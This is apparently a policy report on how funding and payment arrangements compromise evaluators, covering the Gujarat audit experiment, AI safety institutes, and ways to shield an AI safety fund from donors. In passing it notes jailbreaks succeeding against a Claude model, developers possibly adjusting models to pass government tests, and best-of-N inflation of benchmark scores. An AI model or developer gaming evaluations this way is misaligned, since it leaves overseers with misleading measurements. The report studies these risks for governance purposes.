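The best experiment on paying evaluators took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for half of a group of industrial plants, then compared the two halves.

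Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off an auditor for filing false reports. But the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. An audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than it would usually have cost to take and analyse all the samples, and some auditors had apparently not taken them.

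The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor went to which plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
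3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked some plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know about the checks in advance, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

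The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, while the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell there. A plant that barely passed would attract less suspicion than one with a very clean record.

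Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as meeting the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39 per cent of plants in the suspicious band for particulates, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' readings.

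Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system than at their other plants. This makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest firms. It also suggests that professional standards had not been enough to stop clients from influencing the firms' reports.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings were spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The average reduction depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it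 shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings.

Central payment may have contributed to these results, but nobody can tell how much, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and back-checks and had too few plants to test each part separately. They thought some parts would not work alone. If a central fund had paid the auditors but the plants could still choose them, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. In the earlier leniency inequality, random assignment removed the reward for a mild report, and back-checks increased the chance of detection.

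Two findings offer clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they thought checks might happen there too. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison or concerns central payment.

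The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment did not test a fund that the plants had to pay into. Having to pay might have given the plants a reason to lobby over the fund's rules.

The regulator acted on the results. According to 3ie, which helped finance the experiment, the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

### Credit ratings and drug review

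A credit rating is an opinion on whether a borrower will repay its debts. In the common "issuer-pays" arrangement, the borrower pays for its own rating, much as a Gujarati plant paid for its own audit. Duflo and colleagues summarise two 2011 studies that suggest a similar bias in these ratings.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Both studies are observational, so other differences between the agencies or the teams could explain part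 of the results. Still, a bias that grows with the business at stake is what one would expect if payment were the cause.

Fees for drug review in the United States work differently. Under a 1992 law, companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to sell a new drug. The fee is compulsory and is charged whether or not the drug is approved, and the company cannot pick its reviewer. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions, and it renegotiates those deadlines with the industry about every five years.

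The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months to about 14. It also found that a slightly larger share of drugs approved under the new law had later left the market for safety reasons. Withdrawals are so rare that this difference could easily have been chance. Patients also benefited from getting useful drugs earlier.

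The dispute is over whether the extra speed made drugs less safe. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist whose definition of capture this report uses, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff replied that the agency's own data did not support this, and Carpenter's team defended its conclusion. Even if the team is right, the problem may be the deadlines rather than the source of the money, since an agency funded entirely by taxes could face the same deadlines and make the same mistakes. However, the fees and the deadlines were agreed as a package, and the industry took part in the negotiations over both.

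### The alcohol trial that NIH stopped

An American case from 2018 shows how a public funder can invite industry influence. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), planned a trial of moderate drinking costing about $100 million. It would ask thousands of people to have either one alcoholic drink a day or none, then compare their health. Five large alcohol companies pledged about two-thirds of the money through a foundation that raises private funds for NIH.

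After press reports about how the institute had obtained the money, NIH suspended the trial and investigated. It found that institute officials had been discussing the idea with the industry since 2013, before any open competition for the research grant. NIH policy barred staff from soliciting such donations. Some officials had also hidden their contacts from colleagues and favoured a particular scientist, who later won the grant.

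The trial's design was also a problem. It focused on heart disease, where many people hoped moderate drinking would show a benefit, but was too small and short to provide much evidence about cancer, where they expected harm. It could therefore have produced an accurate result that misled the public. NIH closed the trial in June 2018, when it had enrolled only about a hundred people.

The study produced no findings, so nobody can know whether the drinks companies' money would have changed them. But the officials had arranged a study that suited the donors before NIH's ordinary controls applied. The foundation was supposed to keep the companies at a distance, but it could do little about conversations that had begun years earlier. The officials did something very similar to those in the hypothetical £15 million fund, who caused the greatest distortion in that case by rewriting the call to attract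 a donor.

### Industry money in AI research

Studies of AI have so far examined who funds research more than whether funding changes its findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares papers funded by large technology companies with papers they did not fund. The funded papers had a growing citation impact, and leading AI conferences engaged more with them. They were also more insular in their citations and relied more on recent work.

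If company-funded researchers mostly cite one another, officials at a public funding body could mistake a narrow set of ideas for the field's consensus and write them into a call for proposals. House lawmakers raised a similar concern in 2023, when they told NIST that AI safety findings were often self-referential.

The pattern has less worrying explanations. Companies may prefer to fund researchers who are already successful and would be cited more anyway. Papers on the newest language models have to cite recent work because there is little older work on them. The study presents company control over research topics as a possibility, and citations alone could not establish it.

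Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers by developers, of which only nine were about safety evaluations, the subject that matters most to bodies like AISI. Because developers wrote these papers themselves, the count doesn't measure how their funding affects outside researchers. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare independent groups that received developers' money with similar groups that did not, ideally using proposals written before the money arrived.

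A developer that pays for a test may also learn what is in it before its competitors do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage benchmark sponsorship and cites as a real example OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. A sponsor could use this early knowledge to improve its model's score even if the evaluator marked every answer correctly.

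### A simulated evaluator that sells advantages

Dave and colleagues simulated an evaluator that depends on developers for revenue, though they did not simulate sponsorship. The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Over 40 rounds, the companies decide how much to spend on research, safety and their products. The evaluator publishes test scores, which influence customers and investors.

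In the "captured" version, the evaluator sells two advantages. A company can pay to submit several versions of its model and have only the best score count, and it can pay for early information about how new tests are scored. This is a narrower kind of capture than writing a lenient report, because the evaluator never lies about a score.

Extra attempts help because each score is partly luck. If a model's scores average μ and vary with a standard deviation of σ, the simulation's authors approximate the best of N attempts as

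μ + σ√(2 ln N).

With ten attempts, the formula puts the best score about 2.1 standard deviations above the average. The formula overestimates the advantage when N is this small, but the exact figure for normally distributed scores, about 1.5, is still large. Meta did something similar before it released Llama 4, privately testing 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

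The researchers ran two versions of the simulation. In one, the companies, funders and regulator followed fixed rules, and in the other, language models made their decisions. The researchers measured market concentration with an index that adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. The captured evaluator raised this index by 0.041 with fixed rules but lowered it by 0.029 with language models. The first result comes from 30 runs and could well be chance (p ≈ 0.20), and the second comes from only two runs.

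The researchers had also expected a captured evaluator to shift customers towards companies that invest in safety. In the two runs with language models, a company called Apex gained about eight percentage points of market share, but it cut the share of its budget spent on safety by about two points. Average safety spending across all companies fell slightly. The gap between published scores and customers' actual satisfaction widened in both runs, as expected, but by an average of only 0.010.

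They rightly present these results as hypotheses for others to test rather than as predictions. They also removed the usual delay before scores take effect, to give the captured evaluator as much influence as possible. The effects were still small and inconsistent, which is a reason not to assume that every conflict of interest does great damage. The simulation left out lenient reports, so its results are no reason to worry less about them.

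### Applying this to a government AI safety fund

The medical evidence applies best where a developer pays for a particular study or helps to design it, and less well where a developer gives pooled money. A project partner in AISI's Systemic grants, or a donor with earmarked money, could be in the first position. The size of the effect may not carry over at all, because a drug trial's result clearly favours or disappoints the sponsor, and a new theorem about AI training may do neither.

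The Gujarat experiment is a better guide to contracts for testing models. Its auditors faced the same temptation as an evaluator that wants repeat business from a developer, and it changed their incentives directly. But three differences would make the results hard to reproduce in AI.

First, a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a second AI evaluator would need the same model version and level of access, and might still get a different result because it wrote better prompts. Back-checks would therefore catch an invented result more easily than a half-hearted search.

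The supply of evaluators is also much smaller. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, whereas NIST received two bids for its cyber evaluation work. Choosing at random between two firms that both hope to work for the same developers would not achieve much.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants at least once. AISI has no comparable power over developers, so reports to ministers and the public might become more honest without any developer changing its model.

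The drug fees are relevant mainly to compulsory payments. They are a reason to examine what the companies get in return, such as faster decisions, as well as who chooses the reviewers.

The alcohol trial is the closest match for a fund with developers among its donors, because a public body chose the research and companies helped pay for it. There is no evidence that AISI's staff behaved like the NIH officials. Judging by that case, though, the most useful records on the Alignment Project would be the messages between AISI and its first corporate partners, Anthropic and AWS, from before the call for proposals.

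A safety body could also try to measure the effect in its own evaluations, but it would need many of them. Suppose it independently checked reports from two equal groups of evaluators, one chosen by developers and the other assigned by the public body. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as Gujarat's, where the rates of false reports were 29 and 5 per cent, it would need about 37 evaluations in each group. For a difference like the one in the drug trials, where the rates of favourable results were 50 and 64 per cent, it would need about 200 in each. With only a few frontier models to test each year, even a substantial bias could go unnoticed for a long time.

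## Would a government be safer running the tests itself?

A government can employ its own evaluators instead of paying outside ones. A civil servant who tests a model has no contract to renew, so a developer cannot reward a lenient report with repeat business. This removes much of V, the value of future work, from the earlier leniency calculation.

But V stays above zero, because the tester's employer still wants to see the developer's next model, and the tester may want to work for the developer one day. Dependence on access can even be worse for a public body than for a testing firm. A firm that loses one client can look for others, perhaps in a different industry, but a national safety body that lost access to OpenAI's models could not do much of its job.

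In-house testing gives a government more direct control over its priorities. If a new kind of attack appears, managers can start testing for it without writing a call for proposals and convening a panel. However, in-house testing leaves fewer records than a grant scheme, which produces scores and rankings. If managers drop an awkward test before anyone runs it, the only evidence may be an internal plan.

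### What AISI asked for and what it got

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed at a meeting in Downing Street to let the British government test their models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the negotiations that followed. The companies had promised "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that its staff could study how the models worked inside. The companies refused because they feared that the weights might be stolen and that other governments might ask for them too.

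The government dropped the request once it was clear that its planned tests would work through a chat interface. Officials also believed that staying on good terms with the companies was far more important than pressing the request, which could antagonise them and put access at risk.

The companies' refusal to share their model weights changed the terms of the tests, which comes close to proving influence. Harm to the public is harder to show, because weights could do a lot of harm if stolen, and in January 2025 AISI still lacked the expertise and infrastructure to study them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that AISI would ask again "more intensely" if it needed the weights.

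The tests ran on the developers' own computers, so a company might also watch them and adjust its model to pass. The companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models, so its staff asked about a harmless virus, for example, and judged whether the same help would work for a dangerous one. An outside tester would struggle to check that a company kept no logs, so the arrangement depends on trust.

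Developers sometimes give government testers access that customers do not get. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American bodies tested American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do.

### What AISI publishes

AISI has published findings that a developer would probably have preferred to keep quiet. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and found that jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) routinely worked. Anthropic later gave AISI early access to Mythos, so at least one critical finding did not end the relationship.

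AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* assesses the abilities and safeguards of models released up to October 2025. A newer AISI analysis compares named models. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and was four to seven months behind the best closed models. This finding gives customers less reason to pay for a closed model, but Anthropic may not have minded it, because it also gives American companies an argument for restricting Chinese rivals.

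Much of AISI's work stays private. In January 2025, TIME reported that AISI often did not disclose its results, or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Developers publish some of the findings. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Readers can't tell whether those lists are complete or how AISI would have described the same faults. The access agreements would help answer these questions if they stated when a company may object to publication and how long it may delay it.

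### Staff with a past, and a future, in the industry

AISI has recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving has worked for both, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The American centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. Their experience is as useful here as it would be on a grant panel, where they would share decisions with several others. Inside a testing body, though, the same person might design a test, interpret the result and decide what to publish.

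Testers who leave to join a developer also take their knowledge of the test questions with them, and a good test often depends on the developer never having seen the questions. The public body could replace them, but that takes time and money.

AISI has close links to ministers as well. Transformer notes that Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. These links help AISI's findings reach people with power, but they also expose AISI to pressure from a government that wants investment from the companies AISI tests.

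When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked for the narrower remit, but ministers had shown that they could quickly remove a subject from an in-house programme, whereas a university halfway through a grant to study bias could probably have carried on.

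### The American centre in 2026

CAISSI has had much more trouble with the politicians above it. Its official tasks already conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The centre also has to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Slides from NIST (2026) list the spread of AI through the American economy among its focus areas. These instructions could lead the centre to favour developers even if none of them asked it to.

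The centre also has little money. Transformer counts about $15 million for the year, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which is spread over two years. AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

A small testing body has to borrow expertise. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy said that the government had chosen the subject. The two worked under a cooperative research agreement, which lets an American agency share staff and equipment with a company but not pay it, so there was no award for anyone to influence. However, Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, four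 months after the partnership began. Nothing shows that Meta influenced DualChem, but in-house testing did not prevent a developer from holding a stake in a company that helped to write the questions.

In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that this was the reason for the removal. If the worry had been Anthropic's influence, Burns could have stayed out of decisions about its models. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the administration did not explain why. NIST's director has run the centre since.

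In a letter to the commerce secretary that August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the White House had ousted both men. But in the same letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, so it is unproven that the White House forced Fall out.

The public also began to see less of the centre's work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* had announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would allow tests before release. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had removed details of these agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

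In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. In a letter of 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

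The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that is too broad. Several documents appeared after the June instruction:

- In July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered two Chinese models.
- In October, the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises.
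- On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps its users. Comments close on 22 February.

None of these reviews an American developer's model, and the assessment of Kimi K3 shows what the public may be missing. In 41 tasks that tested finding ways to exploit software flaws, the Chinese model never achieved the most serious result, which was running its own code on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The written findings do not name those American models. The bodies may have left the names out because Kimi K3 was their subject, or to avoid advertising the best tools for an attack, but the omission also spared the developers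 some bad publicity.

Protecting American companies does not explain everything, however. Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had told it to study them. American developers seem unlikely to gain from the centre withholding those results.

The rules for testing American models are secret too. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government released 132 pages of records in September, after the campaign group Protect Democracy requested them and sued. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, says the framework has been only "very partly" revealed.

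### Who was interfering, and for whom?

Political interference is the main alternative to capture as an explanation for these events. In June, the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. The centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results apparently made little difference. The business leaders could therefore influence the decision without going through the testers.

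A developer could use that route to help itself or to hurt a rival. Burns's removal and the block on the models both hurt Anthropic, but there is no evidence that another developer asked for either decision or caused the halt to published reports.

These events may also help explain why OpenAI wanted the centre to have more money. The administration had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so OpenAI may have preferred predictable technical reviewers to presidential advisers. Money from Congress would also make the centre less dependent on favours from developers, as long as OpenAI had no say in how the centre spent it.

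The White House has meanwhile drawn the centre closer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber directors. The commerce secretary had invited those two directors to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre also reported informally to the White House.

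Critics fear that closeness will soften the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has some support. The centre had little influence in June, when it was further away, and a White House official said the move was due to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. But NIST had already asked for a larger 2027 budget, so an increase would be weak evidence that closeness had helped.

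The centre can also have influence within government and still speak publicly. Its staff could brief the White House first, then publish on a fixed date. Without publication, outsiders cannot check whether a finding changed between the test and the briefing.

Congress could give the centre some protection. Transformer reported in July that the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A separate draft would also have the centre license outside evaluators. A law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre quietly, but the centre could still stop publishing unless the law required it to continue.

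### Federally funded research centres

The United States has long used federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which fall between the civil service and ordinary contracting. Each works for a government sponsor for many years, but a university, company or non-profit runs it and employs the staff. The non-profit MITRE runs several, including one for cyber security that NIST sponsors. An FFRDC can usually pay specialists more than the civil service can, and it keeps them together for longer than a single contract would.

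The Federal Acquisition Regulation has traditionally required these centres to be objective and free from organisational conflicts of interest. The sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years at a time. It must bar the centre from competing with private firms for most federal work, and state whether the centre may work for anyone besides its sponsor. In return, the centre can see confidential data from the government and its suppliers that an ordinary contractor would not see.

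These rules make an FFRDC less dependent on developers' money, because a centre that cannot sell them its services has no repeat business to protect. But the rules do not necessarily apply to the centre's parent. RAND runs several FFRDCs, and the wider organisation could still accept Open Philanthropy's money. Outside its federal centres, MITRE tests security products for vendors that pay to take part. Microsoft and two other large vendors pulled out of the 2025 round, citing other priorities. There is no proof that they feared the results, but their departure shows how easily a company can leave a voluntary test.

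A developer can also work closely with an FFRDC without hiring it. In 2024, OpenAI published advice on testing language models' cyber abilities jointly with the Software Engineering Institute, a military-sponsored FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University. That year, Los Alamos National Laboratory, another FFRDC, agreed to work with OpenAI on biological evaluations, and OpenAI later agreed to supply models for one of the laboratory's supercomputers. Both collaborations had an obvious public purpose, but they also gave a developer a part in designing tests, and restrictions on outside income do not cover that form of influence.

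Sponsoring agreements also do not free a centre from politics. In April 2025, MITRE's funding for running the world's main public catalogue of software flaws came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. A sponsor can usually also decide whether a centre may release its work. The agreements keep most of FFRDCs' income independent of developers, but not their access, their collaborations or their staff's later jobs.

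### Choosing between them

| | In-house testing | Grants and contracts | FFRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of priorities | Fast and direct, but with few public records | Slower, with more records; recipients and donors can shape the work | The sponsor decides, usually over several years |
| Expertise | Strong at AISI, thin at CAISSI | Wide choice in research, very narrow in frontier testing | Stable, with more freedom on pay |
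| Dependence on developers for access | High if access is voluntary | High, and developers can favour friendlier evaluators | High if access is voluntary |
| Exposure to ministers | Highest | Lower once the award has begun | Moderate, through funding and renewal |
| Ability to publish | Ministers and access terms can prevent it | Usually best for university grants | Often needs the sponsor's approval |

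In-house testing makes most sense for work that needs state secrets or has to start within days. Outside researchers are a better choice for studies that could embarrass ministers as well as developers. Funding both gives some protection against suppression, because a minister who silences the official testers does not automatically silence university researchers.

If the public tester is weak, the alternative may be one that developers pay. In a September 2026 accord with President Trump, leading AI companies promised to work with outside auditors, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they have since committed to hiring them by the end of the year. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit these auditors' access or stop using them. If CAISSI cannot publish its own findings about the same models, the public will have to rely more on firms whose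 next contract depends on the companies they examine.

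## How could a research fund be shielded from its donors and recipients?

University researchers can keep publishing when ministers silence the official testers, but that helps little if a developer has already steered the fund that pays them. The main danger in a grant scheme is agenda capture, in which developers influence which questions get funded. Even the most careful reviewers cannot correct this. One long-running attempt to deal with a similar danger comes from air pollution research.

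### Half from the regulator, half from the car makers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect people's health. According to HEI slides, the idea came from talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives, who wanted science that both sides could trust.

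HEI gets half of its core money from the EPA and half from vehicle makers (Heierbacher 2010, *Health Effects Institute (United States)*). The two sponsors want different things. People might suspect the EPA, which regulates cars, of wanting to find harm, and the makers of wanting to find none. If either sponsor withdrew, HEI would lose half of its core budget, but that sponsor would look as though it feared the results.

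The industry's half comes from many companies. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the General Accounting Office, counted 24 contributing manufacturers. If they had paid equal shares, each would have supplied about 2 per cent of the core money, compared with OpenAI's one-fifth share of the Alignment Project's funding.

The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on HEI's board. The board then appoints two committees without asking the sponsors for approval. The Research Committee runs competitions, picks the projects and oversees them. The Review Committee, which has no part in choosing or overseeing studies, examines the finished work and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes every result along with the commentary.

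Separating the committees matters because people who chose a study may be slow to admit that it was badly designed. A sponsor would also have to influence both committees to get HEI to fund a flattering study and then endorse it.

Sponsors have one formal way to influence the research agenda. The Research Committee writes a five-year plan with input from them and other interested parties, according to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*. A car maker could use this stage to argue for more research on pollution from power stations. The EPA can argue back, which makes it harder for the industry to set the agenda alone. But neither sponsor has much reason to propose a study that would embarrass both.

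### Checking the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known test involved a study it had not funded. Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, they reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least. The EPA relied on this study, and on a larger one using American Cancer Society data, when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard would not make the data public because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so it asked HEI to arrange an independent check.

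An expert panel appointed by HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The team worked in two stages:

1. It compared samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the original calculations.
2. It tried other statistical methods and added factors that the Harvard researchers had left out, to see whether the link between pollution and death would disappear.

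A separate panel reviewed the team's work. In July 2000, HEI published the results, which reproduced Harvard's main finding almost exactly. The link between particles and deaths also held under most of the alternative methods, though it was stronger among less educated people. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, which made it harder to say how much of the harm came from particles.

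Half of HEI's core money came from an industry that would probably have gained from a different result. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that HEI's design can produce findings unwelcome to its funders. But Congress, the EPA and the press were all watching, and a sponsor would have found it much easier to interfere with an obscure study.

Some critics were not satisfied. The raw data remained private, and in 2013 the House Science Committee subpoenaed the EPA for them. Repeating the analysis also could not correct any flaws in how Harvard had chosen the cities or measured their air.

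HEI can also be slow. In 1986, GAO counted 49 HEI projects with an estimated cost of $15 million. HEI had finished four of them in its first six years. The reanalysis appeared three years after the EPA had set its limits. Developers would replace several generations of AI models during a three-year wait.

HEI has since copied its structure in an energy programme. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists the EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and a private foundation as its backers. HEI Energy says that one committee again selects the studies and another reviews them.

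A government could build an AI safety fund in the same way, but developers would have less reason to join. The EPA could tighten emission limits whether or not car makers helped pay for research, so they had an interest in making the science credible, but AISI cannot impose limits. HEI's researchers could also test exhaust from cars that anyone could buy, whereas AI researchers often need the developer's permission to examine a closed model.

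### Conditions on the donors' money

A fund that cannot copy HEI's whole model could still adopt individual safeguards. The simplest is to accept only pooled money. HEI does this for its core research, but other organisations support special projects, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*. Under strict pooling, some donors may give less or stay away, as Canada might have done if the Alignment Project had not let it support Canadian researchers. Pooling also would not stop officials from rewriting a call to attract donors' money.

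A cap on any one donor's share makes the threat to leave less frightening. If everyone else has given P, and no donor may supply more than a share *c* of the total, the most that the fund can accept from one donor is

*c* × P ÷ (1 − *c*).

The Alignment Project had about £21.4 million apart from OpenAI's £5.6 million. Capping each donor at 10 per cent of the fund would have limited OpenAI to about £2.4 million, and the fund would have turned away £3.2 million, enough for about seven projects of average size. This cap would also fail if several developers wanted the same thing, since five of them giving 10 per cent each would supply half the money. A second cap, on the industry's combined share, would limit their combined influence.

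Donors that pay year by year can leave after a study they dislike. A commitment for several years, paid at the start, removes this threat until renewal. The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). A multi-year award is weaker protection than money already received, but donors might offer less if they have to pay early. The fund could also stagger the commitments so they don't all end in the same year. Model credits are harder to secure in advance, because the company has to keep providing the service and may retire the model before the research is finished.

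### The agenda and the people who score proposals

None of these conditions reveals who shaped the priorities. To show that, a fund would need to publish dated drafts of its call, the comments it received from developers, and the final version. Publishing the scores and the ranking would show whether officials had passed over a project that the reviewers liked. Reviewers may write less frankly if applicants can identify them, and applicants may not want rivals to see their ideas, but a fund could release numbers and broad topics without names. These records would make influence easier to detect, but they would deter a donor only if somebody read them.

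Recusal means that reviewers withdraw from decisions in which they have a stake. A waiting period extends the rule to people who have recently left a developer. The European Food Safety Authority applies a two-year period to many of its experts' former industry roles. A reviewer who hopes to join a developer next year can still satisfy both rules, so a fund might also ask reviewers not to take such a job for some time after serving. Many good reviewers would probably refuse to give up a career move for a few days of reviewing.

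The supply of reviewers is already small. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which has called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of developers. He finds the same people in several of the organisations and argues that many of the organisations developed with effective altruism funding. One board member of METR, which tests frontier models, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, another Forum member. If a fund treated every shared adviser or donor as a conflict, a bid from one of these groups could rule out reviewers from several others.

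Bak-Coleman also points to Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight and once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley later organised a public letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, so a reviewer who used to work for a developer will not necessarily side with it. A funding body could recruit from statistics or computer security instead, but those reviewers would know less about frontier models and might have to trust the applicants more.

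A lottery among proposals of similar merit reduces the power of any one reviewer, as in AISI's plan for partly random shortlisting. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for small exploratory grants since 2013. In a survey of its applicants, 63 per cent accepted the method for those grants and 25 per cent opposed it, but the survey did not test whether the lottery blocked anyone's influence. Because chance separates the winners from equally good losers, researchers could also compare the two groups years later to learn how an award with developer money had changed people's work.

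### Freedom to publish and room for awkward questions

HEI's promise to publish positive and negative results alike protects against a sponsor that wants to bury a finding. An unconditional right to publish is riskier in AI, since a paper could reveal how to get round a model's safeguards before the developer has repaired them. A fixed delay would reduce this risk. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days before they publish, and a public funding body could set a similar limit that no donor or partner may extend. That body, rather than the developer, would decide whether a detail was too dangerous to release at all.

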